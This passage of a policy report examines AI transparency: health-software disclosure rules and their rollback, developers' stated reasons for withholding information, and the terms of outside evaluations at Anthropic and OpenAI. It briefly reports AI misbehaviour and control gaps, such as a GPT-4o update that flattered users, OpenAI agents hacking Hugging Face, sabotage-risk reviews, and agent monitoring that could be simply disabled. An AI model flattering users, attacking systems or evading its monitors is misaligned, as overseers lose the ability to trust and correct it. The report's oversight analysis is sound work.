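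The source attributes include who developed and funded the tool, which patients it is for, how the company tested it and how well it performed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the company must disclose whether the tool uses specific demographic data, such as a patient's race.

The company must also report on fairness in test data from the same source as the training data. The rule doesn't specify which groups to compare or require a separate result for each. If the company has no results from an outside hospital, it can mark that entry as unavailable, even though that entry would have been the most useful one for Epic's sepsis tool.

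Hospital staff can read the source attributes in plain language inside the software, but patients and the rest of the public get only a summary of how each company manages the risks of its tools. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encourages doctors and nurses to say "show me the source attributes!" to their managers and suppliers.

Researchers therefore can't measure compliance by searching websites, as the students did in New York. They would need access to the software in many hospitals, and the tools and versions may differ between hospitals.

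### The rollback

In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the source attributes, and the final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the rule removes both the source attributes and the duty to manage the tools' risks. The old requirements apply until the change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

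The American Hospital Association, whose members buy the software, asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons. The agency argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

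The first reason is plausible. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) re-examined interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared less about technical details than about what to do with a tool's output. But the study was small and took place outside the United States, and ONC's evidence that Americans ignored the attributes came from software companies, which wanted the rule removed.

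Even if ONC is right about clinicians, hospital committees are more important readers of this information. Nonalgorithmic notes that they use it to decide which tools to buy and, later, to check whether a tool works as promised. Committees can still ask for the information in their contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff to assess the answers.

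The FDA and the discrimination rule only partly fill the gap. Many decision-support tools fall outside FDA medical device review, and a ban on discrimination doesn't by itself provide hospitals with the test results they would need to detect it. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next set of rules, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), but it hasn't committed to new disclosure requirements.

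Records from actual use can reveal things that a description written beforehand would not. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments before patients receive them. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that approvals rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

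That figure shows how much patients depended on the human review, but it isn't necessarily an error rate, because a system designed to be cautious might send every doubtful case to a person. The public learned of it only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued for the records. The approval rates don't show whether the AI treated groups of patients differently.

### Comparing the rules

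The table compares what the two sets of rules require with what general-purpose developers do. State laws on frontier models concern catastrophic risks, so they don't change the first row.

| Subject | Are group results required? | Who publishes or supplies them? | Can the public read them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | No | The developer, if it chooses | Yes, if published |
| Hiring tools under Local Law 144 | Yes, by sex, by race and ethnicity, and in combination | The employer or employment agency | Yes, on its website |
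| Health-record software until 28 December 2026 | A fairness result, but not one for each group | The software company | No, only users of the software |
| Health-record software from 28 December 2026 | No | The software company, if a customer's contract requires it | Usually not |

People can also use general-purpose models for the same work as specialised tools. A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into an ordinary chatbot gets no source attributes, because the chatbot isn't part of the certified software. If an employer uses the same chatbot to rank job applicants, Local Law 144 may require the employer to publish an audit, but it requires nothing from the chatbot's developer.

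Developers and employers could test for uneven results before hiring begins. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* reports moderate differences between groups in a kind of name-swap test on applications for teaching jobs. Such a test can't show whom an employer will eventually hire, but a developer could publish the results with the model, so employers wouldn't first have to collect months of data on real applicants.

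## What reasons do firms give for withholding information, and how strong are they?

AI developers have good reasons to withhold some details, such as the exact prompts that defeat their safeguards. But they often give the same reasons for withholding facts that would not help attackers or competitors.

In 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to be open about their safety evaluations unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", in the wording Fortune quotes. Weighing harm against benefit is a sensible test, but each company applies it to its own secrets. The result also depends on what is being withheld, since a company's need to hide how it built a model is not in itself a reason to hide how often the model fails a safety test.

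Companies state most of their reasons openly. Fear of lawsuits is the main exception, because researchers infer it from what companies leave out.

### Competition and trade secrets

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of such large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time. Three years earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

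Google made the competitive argument in more detail in its 2025 answers to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company feared that competitors could work out its approach by combining facts such as how much computing power it used and how many parameters its model had.

This is a real possibility. Engineers often use a rule of thumb:

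training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training data

Suppose a company announces that it used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a one-trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token. A rival can then calculate that the company trained it on about 8 trillion tokens. If the company gives only the number of operations, the rival can't distinguish this model from one with 200 billion parameters trained on 42 trillion tokens. The argument therefore supports withholding two of the three numbers, but Google withheld all three.

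The table lists some of the questions on which Google scored zero, with its reasons and the companies that did earn the point.

| What Google withheld | Google's reason | Companies that disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Competitors could infer its methods; attackers could reverse engineer them | IBM, Writer |
| Cost of building the model | Competitors could learn about its research spending and product plans | IBM, Writer |
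| Energy used in training | Precise, consistent measurement is not yet feasible | IBM, Writer |
| Main public datasets | Attackers could tamper with the data or extract private information | At least AI21 Labs and IBM |
| Amount of training data | None | Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Sources of licensed data | None | IBM |
| Code and prompts for risk tests | None | IBM |

IBM disclosed everything in the table, and its total of 95 is the highest in the index's three editions. Wan and colleagues quote IBM's estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, with $4 million spent on processing data and $2 million each on experiments with settings, the main training run and later training. The developer Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million.

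IBM's example shows that a company can publish these facts and stay in business, but Google might lose more by doing so. Granite 3 8B is a small model that anyone can download, and IBM markets it largely on its trustworthiness. Google competes to have the most capable model, so its methods are probably more useful to rivals. When DeepSeek published the training method for its R1 model in January 2025, other groups soon began to reproduce it.

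Competition is a good reason to withhold training methods and detailed designs, a weaker reason to withhold a rounded cost figure, and a still weaker reason to withhold most safety results. A rival can already buy access to Gemini and measure how often it refuses harmful requests, so Google would reveal little by publishing that rate. When OpenAI released its GPT-4 report in 2023, it withheld the model's size but published a long account of the model's risks.

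### Misuse of dangerous findings

A detailed report on a dangerous capability can also serve as instructions. If a company publishes the prompts that helped a novice plan a biological attack, along with the model's best answers, an attacker could use them. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives two reasons for redacting text: the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity.

Researchers can often publish a finding without the dangerous details. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues reported that they had reversed the goal of a drug-discovery model so that it generated toxic molecules. In less than six hours it produced 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. They published the number and the time, which was enough for policymakers to grasp the danger, but kept most of the molecules secret.

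Publishing even a score helps criminals somewhat, because they can use it to choose a model. But companies already advertise how well their models do in biology and coding, and a criminal can try several models. Customers and legislators lose much more when a company hides the result, because they can't run the most dangerous tests themselves.

The risk of misuse justifies withholding prompts, answers and laboratory steps, but it rarely justifies withholding the number of trials, the overall score or the company's threshold for concern.

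OpenAI's safety argument in 2023 was partly different, since knowing a model's size doesn't tell anyone how to cause harm. OpenAI was concerned that technical details could help others build equally powerful models sooner, perhaps with less care. This is plausible for a new training method. But Anthropic and Google both released models of similar strength within about a year, so secrecy about GPT-4 delayed them only briefly, if at all. They might have done it sooner if OpenAI had published everything, but there is no way to test this.

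### Security of models and safeguards

Google mainly cites security as its reason for not describing its training data. If attackers know which web pages a developer will collect, they can change those pages to influence the next model. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in one such dataset.

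The risk of attack is a strong reason not to publish a full list of web addresses. But developers need to name only their five largest public sources to meet the transparency index's criterion, and an attacker can already guess that a large model was trained on Wikipedia. The number of tokens or the share of text in Spanish would be even less useful to an attacker. Google withheld both without giving a reason.

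Google also cited security when it declined to say whether any outside party has direct access to the data. Letting an auditor inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement is much less risky than publishing a list, and naming the auditor is even less risky.

Companies also have to protect model weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described their measures against theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for not answering other questions. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company can disclose this much with little or no loss of security. Some companies published this information for the first time because the index asked for it.

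These descriptions are fairly general. A company can say that two employees must approve access to the weights without naming them or saying where it stores the files. The index's evidence supports disclosing this much but doesn't show whether companies should publish more.

The security argument is strongest for a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring of AI agents did not cover all of their activity and that there were simple ways to disable it. The company kept the specific weaknesses out of the public version so that they would not end up in search engines or in the data used to train future models. The public version still gave figures for how much activity the monitoring covered, so readers could see roughly how large the gap was without learning how to exploit it.

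### Spoiled tests

Google told the index that it withholds its safety prompts "to prevent overfitting", or training to the test. That is a good reason to protect prompts still in use, but a company could publish them after replacing them so that outsiders could check its earlier results.

In its answer on how far its training data overlaps with its tests, Google described several methods for removing test questions from the data but didn't give the overlap that remained. Saying, for example, that 3% of a test's questions also appeared in the training data would not reveal any of them. The need to keep questions secret therefore can't explain why Google withheld this number, or why no other company in the index adequately disclosed one.

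### Lawsuits and liability

Companies don't usually say they withhold information because they fear being sued. Wan and colleagues think this fear may explain why companies publish few risk results and why they say little about training data while copyright holders are suing several of them.

Lawsuits can cost developers large sums. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors accused it of using pirated books. A developer that lists the sources of its training data may give other authors the evidence they need. A system card that describes a danger can also help an injured person prove that the company knew about it.

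But secrecy gives companies less legal protection than it seems to. A court can order a company to hand over its internal test results, and jurors may judge the company more harshly if it hid a danger. A customer may also have a claim if the company failed to warn of a known risk.

Fear of copyright claims also doesn't explain some of the evidence well. Google gave no reason for withholding its sources of licensed data, although it had presumably paid for permission to use the data. Listing its licences could help Google in court, unless the list also drew attention to data it had not licensed. Commercial secrecy explains Google's decision at least as well.

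Even if the inference is right, it explains companies' behaviour but doesn't justify it. People have a stronger claim to know about a risk when it could give them grounds to sue. A company can reasonably keep its lawyers' advice private, but not the test results the advice is about.

Lawmakers could reduce firms' fear of lawsuits without letting them withhold the facts. In American aviation, for example, courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, though lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would encourage frank analysis, but it would need to leave injured people a way to obtain the underlying facts.

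### Contracts with customers and suppliers

A contract may forbid a developer from revealing the price of a publisher's archive or the fact that a particular customer uses its model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists contractual obligations to third parties as one reason for redacting a risk report.

Contractual confidentiality counts as a legitimate reason for withholding information on some questions in the transparency index. For instance, a company can earn the point for licensed data by stating that its contracts forbid it from disclosing what it pays. Google could have used this option on the question about compensation, but it wrote that it does not publicly disclose the information and scored zero. That suggests contracts were not the main obstacle, although Google may have preferred not to discuss its contracts at all.

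Developers also help write these contracts, so a developer that cites one as its reason for withholding information is relying partly on its own choice. Large developers have enough bargaining power to insist on an exception for safety information, at least in new contracts.

Contracts can justify withholding prices and customers' names and data, but they are a poor reason for withholding a developer's tests of its own model. If a contract with an outside testing firm prevents the developer from publishing a result, the developer can say so and name the firm, or ask the firm for permission to publish.

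### Previews and minor updates

According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. A reasonable argument for this is that an experimental model may change every week, so a full report could be out of date by the time the company finished it. Early users can also find problems that the report should cover.

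The argument works for a trial with a few hundred testers who know what they are trying, but not for a public release such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer could publish a short, dated summary for the preview and replace it with a full report later.

Companies sometimes argue that a model isn't new or powerful enough to need a report, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. Repeating months of biological testing after every small change would be wasteful, but small changes can have large effects on users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was then almost a year old, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and acknowledged that its release process had no specific test for this behaviour.

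A company can fairly skip a test if it explains why a change to the model couldn't have affected the result. That a model is "not at the frontier" may be a good enough reason to skip tests of severe risks, but not tests of bias or flattery.

### Cost, lack of time and refusals to take part

Ten of the companies that Wan and colleagues contacted didn't take part in the 2025 index. The researchers name nine: Stability AI and Zhipu AI, which never replied, and 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined. The researchers report three of the reasons they heard but don't say which companies gave them.

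One company said its team was too busy to prepare a report. Preparing one for the index does take a lot of work. Companies had four weeks, with up to two more on request, to collect answers to 100 questions from different teams and check which they could release. Reuel and colleagues designed their Evaluation Cards partly to avoid this kind of burden.

Preparing the report costs little compared with building a model. If four employees worked on it for all six weeks, at $5,000 each per week, it would cost $120,000. That is 1.2% of what IBM spent on Granite 3 8B, and larger models cost far more. Lack of time can excuse a late answer or a skipped question from a small company, but a company as large as Apple or Microsoft would be too busy only because it had chosen to use its staff for something else.

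Another company said that this type of transparency is not appropriate for firms that sell to other businesses. Its customers can ask for information privately, so it may see no need to publish it. However, the index's three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. The four companies in this category, these three and Amazon, averaged 68 points, compared with about 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Private disclosure also leaves out small customers with little bargaining power and people who are affected by a model but never buy it, such as job applicants.

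The third company said it does not consider itself an AI developer. A company that only builds products on other firms' models can't describe how those firms trained them, but it can still name the model and its supplier, and report how it tested its own product. The researchers contacted companies they regarded as developers of foundation models, so they evidently disagreed with this company's description of itself.

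The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also cited lack of time on two points in its August 2026 risk report. The excuse is more believable here than usual, because Anthropic's policy requires each report to describe the situation as it stood no more than 30 days before publication. A longer deadline would make the report more complete but less current. Anthropic could avoid this choice by publishing on time and adding the missing material a few weeks later.

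### What Anthropic redacts from its risk reports

Anthropic marks the text it removes from its risk reports, which makes its decisions easier to study than those of a company that leaves a subject out. Its Responsible Scaling Policy gives a non-exhaustive list of four grounds for redaction: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy.

In the policy, the firm promises to disclose every redaction and to aim for a brief justification, but warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". Marking redactions is much better than leaving gaps unmarked, but it doesn't show readers how much is missing.

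The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one item only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell from the list what the appendix was about. That entry and the next appendix both start on page 100, so readers also can't tell from the page numbers whether Anthropic removed a paragraph or 30 pages. The next appendix gives an overview of how the company protects its model weights and describes notable security controls, which is another sign that some disclosure about security is safe.

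Readers can learn slightly more from METR, the company's outside reviewer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses the February report's section on the risks of automating AI research, lists the evidence METR used, including a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one. METR also tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on non-public evidence. Readers still don't know how long the five passages are, but they know that someone outside the company has read them.

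For the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic showed the removed text to an internal team that looks for weaknesses in its arguments and to its technical employees more broadly. It also planned to show it to some external reviewers. The company asks these readers whether the redactions are appropriate. This is a useful check on excessive secrecy, although employees may see the commercial reasons for a cut more easily than outsiders.

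In the August report, Anthropic redacted one incident in full. According to The Next Web, the company had Claude read the account and published the model's objection to the redaction. Publishing this criticism was candid, but Anthropic trained Claude, and readers can't assess the objection without seeing the incident. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the report when the article appeared.

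Anthropic's policy sensibly counts a report as "significantly redacted" if the missing text is important enough that someone reading only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with the company's conclusions. Counting removed pages would be a worse test, because one deleted sentence about a failed safeguard could matter more than a long technical appendix.

Anthropic could borrow another rule from American government. Under the Freedom of Information Act, federal agencies that redact a document must show how much they deleted and which exemption they relied on, unless showing this would harm an interest that the exemption protects. A developer could do the same by writing, for example, "240 words removed: unfixed weakness in monitoring".

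### Partial and delayed disclosure

A developer with a good reason to withhold a detail can usually publish something else in its place, and the best substitute depends on the reason.

| Option | Reasons it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Misuse, security, spoiled tests | The company chooses what to include |
| Range instead of an exact figure | Competition | The range may cover both safe and worrying values |
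| Delayed publication | Competition, fixable security flaws, spoiled tests, lack of time | Too late for the first users |
| Disclosure to a regulator | Competition, misuse, security, some contracts | The public can't check it |
| Stated reason for the gap | Any, especially contracts, previews and cost | The reason may be false or incomplete |

A summary is most useful if it includes the most important number. Urbina and colleagues, for example, reported the figure of 40,000 molecules. Writing only "We found some concerning results" would have told readers almost nothing, without protecting any more secrets.

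Publishing ranges instead of exact figures would address much of Google's concern about computing power. If a company said it used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations to train a model with one trillion parameters, a rival could conclude only that the training data was between 1.7 and 17 trillion tokens. The transparency index already accepts figures rounded to one significant digit. For a safety result, the company should also state which side of its threshold the exact figure falls on, because a success rate of "10% to 30%" isn't much help if the company would have stopped the release at 20%.

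Delaying disclosure works well because many secrets lose their value over time. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, and a competitor would learn far less from the model's size then than in 2023. Software companies already delay disclosing security flaws. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally gives other companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. An AI developer could follow the same rule for weaknesses in its monitoring, with exceptions for any it cannot fix. But it should publish its main safety results at release, when people are deciding whether to use the model.

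Confidential disclosure suits information that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on balancing secrecy against openness. Developers now have to send some information to regulators in California and the EU. Regulators can then check a company's reasons for secrecy against the facts, provided they have enough expert staff and the company answers fully.

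After Anthropic reported three security incidents involving its models, members of Congress asked it for details. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered several questions. The legislators still wanted to know which models, types of evaluation and period the company's review of 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. They also asked for the prompts given to the models and records of the models' reasoning.

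The case for withholding is stronger for some of these details than for others. The prompts and reasoning records might help someone repeat an attack, so Anthropic could reasonably offer to show them in private. The dates and model names would be of little use to an attacker, but without them outsiders can't tell whether three incidents in 141,006 runs is a low rate across all of Anthropic's testing or a count from only part of it.

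Stating a reason for each gap is the easiest option, and a developer can combine it with any of the others. Google did this for some of the index's questions, so outsiders can now dispute its reasons. For a safety test, the reason should also make clear whether the company ran the test. "We tested this model and will publish the score once we have fixed the weakness" gives a customer reason to be careful. "We did not run this test because the model cannot browse the web" may be a good explanation, and the customer can check whether it is true.

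## Can outsiders check what a developer reports?

Anyone can test how a released model behaves. But outsiders need the developer's cooperation to check what it did before release or what it knows about its unreleased models. The developer therefore usually chooses who checks and has some say over what they publish.

### Five ways to check

The simplest check is to use the product. A university or newspaper can open an ordinary account, run its own tests and publish the results without asking permission. These tests can show how often a chatbot gives harmful answers with its safeguards on. But if the chatbot refuses to help with a virus, the tester can't tell whether the information is missing from the model or a filter blocked the answer.

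Outsiders can also check a few claims about how a company behaves. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the FMTI researchers gave OpenAI a point for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. OpenAI received the point for the disclosure alone. Website owners can check in their access logs whether GPTBot obeys a block, although they couldn't identify an OpenAI crawler there if it used another name.

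Developers also hire outsiders to test models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that these testers received early versions of GPT-5, some without safeguards, and in several cases records of the model's reasoning. Such tests can reveal abilities that don't appear in the public version. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, in money or free use of its models, though some decline, and the payment never depends on the result.

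OpenAI also reviews and approves what these testers publish, to protect confidential information and catch factual errors. Under its sample contract terms, the output of any unreleased version of a model is confidential. If a tester finds a problem in an early version and OpenAI changes the model before launch, the tester may need permission to describe the problem even after launch.

In a review of internal evidence, outsiders read the company's documents and question its staff. They can find gaps in its argument and compare the public report with the private one, but they depend on the company's records. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports this way. It takes no payment for risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but it accepts access and free model use from developers. METR's *Updates* records that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six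 months to August 2026. It therefore doesn't need developers' fees, though it still depends on them for access.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can ask its engineers about a surprising result. Embedding evaluators is the best way to find evidence that nobody at the company thought to include in a report, but the company still decides which systems and subjects they can examine.

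A formal audit compares what a company did with a fixed set of rules. Illinois will require one every year from 2028. A favourable audit would show that the company had followed its own framework, which might still be weak.

| Form of checking | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | What can it see? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | The evaluator itself | The evaluator or its funders | The released product | The evaluator |
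| Test under contract | The developer | Usually the developer | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards | The developer approves it, under OpenAI's 2025 terms |
| Review of internal evidence | The developer | METR's own funders, in its reviews | Unredacted reports, internal documents, answers from staff | METR, subject to redactions |
| Embedded evaluation | The developer | Varies | Internal tools, unreleased models, staff | Varies |
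| Formal audit (Illinois, from 2028) | The developer | The developer | Unredacted documents | The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy |

### The dispute over publication rights

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", but that developers should be able to protect sensitive information.

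Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that the main developers signed at the end of September included independent evaluation but no details of how it should work.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them could take trade secrets to rivals. The parties had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from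 working at another at the same time.

By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one of Reuters' sources. Anthropic said the claim that it sought significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

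OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information as standard practice, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

The account of the talks depends on anonymous sources, but the companies' replies support part of it. Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but a company that can remove the evidence for a finding can undermine it without approving the whole report.

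Reuters also saw a contract showing that developers can already stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. (*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) gets this clause backwards.) Such clauses are normal in business, and their effect depends on what counts as confidential. One of the sample terms OpenAI published in 2025 defines confidential information to include the evaluator's own work product.

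The companies' worries about leaks have some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. That is a good reason for strict security, but not for letting companies control an evaluator's conclusions.

### What Anthropic agreed to

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access.

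Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools much like those its own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

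Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will get more information than SecureBio and won't need approval. Amodei's September promise therefore holds for METR but not yet for all evaluators.

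Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is there by invitation. But METR can publish its reports, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

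Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Its first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to a headline that Stan links to, Anthropic is paying Faculty. The fee is probably trivial for a firm as big as Accenture. Accenture's commercial partnership with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude, announced in December 2025, is a bigger concern.

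### What OpenAI agreed to

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, OpenAI named four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can see some of what OpenAI's researchers can see, such as unreleased model versions, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each firm will do. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

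Apollo has published its terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for them merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the logs don't show this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. This protects OpenAI from having office gossip published, but makes interviews much less useful for uncovering things that nobody wrote down.

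NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman originally promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can interview, and that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these limits come from the announcements themselves.

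The blogger thezvi is more generous. He considers the four assessors good choices and their investigations valuable, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge. His view seems right, since OpenAI had no legal obligation to give the assessors access but hasn't yet done what Altman said it would.

### Edits to the Hugging Face report

The disagreement over editing had a precedent in August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, published their investigation of the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI gave feedback on the draft and redacted non-public information before publication.

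According to Reuters, METR and Redwood said OpenAI's feedback led them to reorganise the report, make it clearer, and alter its tone and what it emphasised, but that they cut nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. Both groups still endorsed the findings and spoke well of the access OpenAI gave them in the end. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps.

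The evaluators also admitted, as few do in public, that when drafting, editing and redacting their report they considered the risk that a harsh one would deter developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. OpenAI could influence the report in this way even without a veto. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost".

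The researchers were also short of time, and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it. Mother Jones quotes their warning that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The report is still good evidence for what the researchers found, but they may have missed things.

### The UK AI Security Institute

A developer can also refuse outside testing. In early September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The decision raised fears in Britain that only the American government would be able to review the most advanced models.

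The institute could not make Anthropic submit its model, because no British law requires developers to do so. It could still test the public version, but only after release and with the safeguards on.

The refusal doesn't show that the model was unsafe or that nobody else had tested it. The breach was temporary, since Anthropic named the institute as an evaluator of a later model, Mythos 5.2. But readers can't tell from a list of a model's outside testers whether the developer turned others down.

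### When outsiders tested a published claim

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) provides the most detailed confirmation of a developer's claim. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, questioned key employees, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions its argument depended on.

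METR then rated each claim on whether the evidence was adequate, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with it. It agreed that the risk was low for all nine routes to disaster Anthropic had considered. But it only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims behind this conclusion, including that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might act on bad motives without spelling them out, but considered this unlikely.

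Anthropic's report improved during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Some of the problems in the final version were new, so Anthropic fixed more than the drop in the totals suggests. METR also judged that the redactions were reasonable and that the public version of Anthropic's report marked them all.

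A later review by METR was less favorable. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk could still have been very low.

Outside reviewers can also improve a test before the developer publishes its results. In 2025, OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to be more dangerous so that it could estimate what an attacker could achieve after downloading them. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat this, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the training process in response, recorded which recommendations it adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

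When the public can use a model, outsiders can find gaps between what the developer announced and what it released. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The released version solved about 10% when the research institute Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Chance can't explain the difference, because the margin of error on Epoch's set of 290 problems was about 3.5 percentage points.

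But OpenAI may have used more computing power and an earlier set of 180 problems, and the model it released was not the one it had tested in December. The original claim may therefore have been true. It was still a poor guide to what customers got. (Epoch wasn't entirely independent either, since OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath.)

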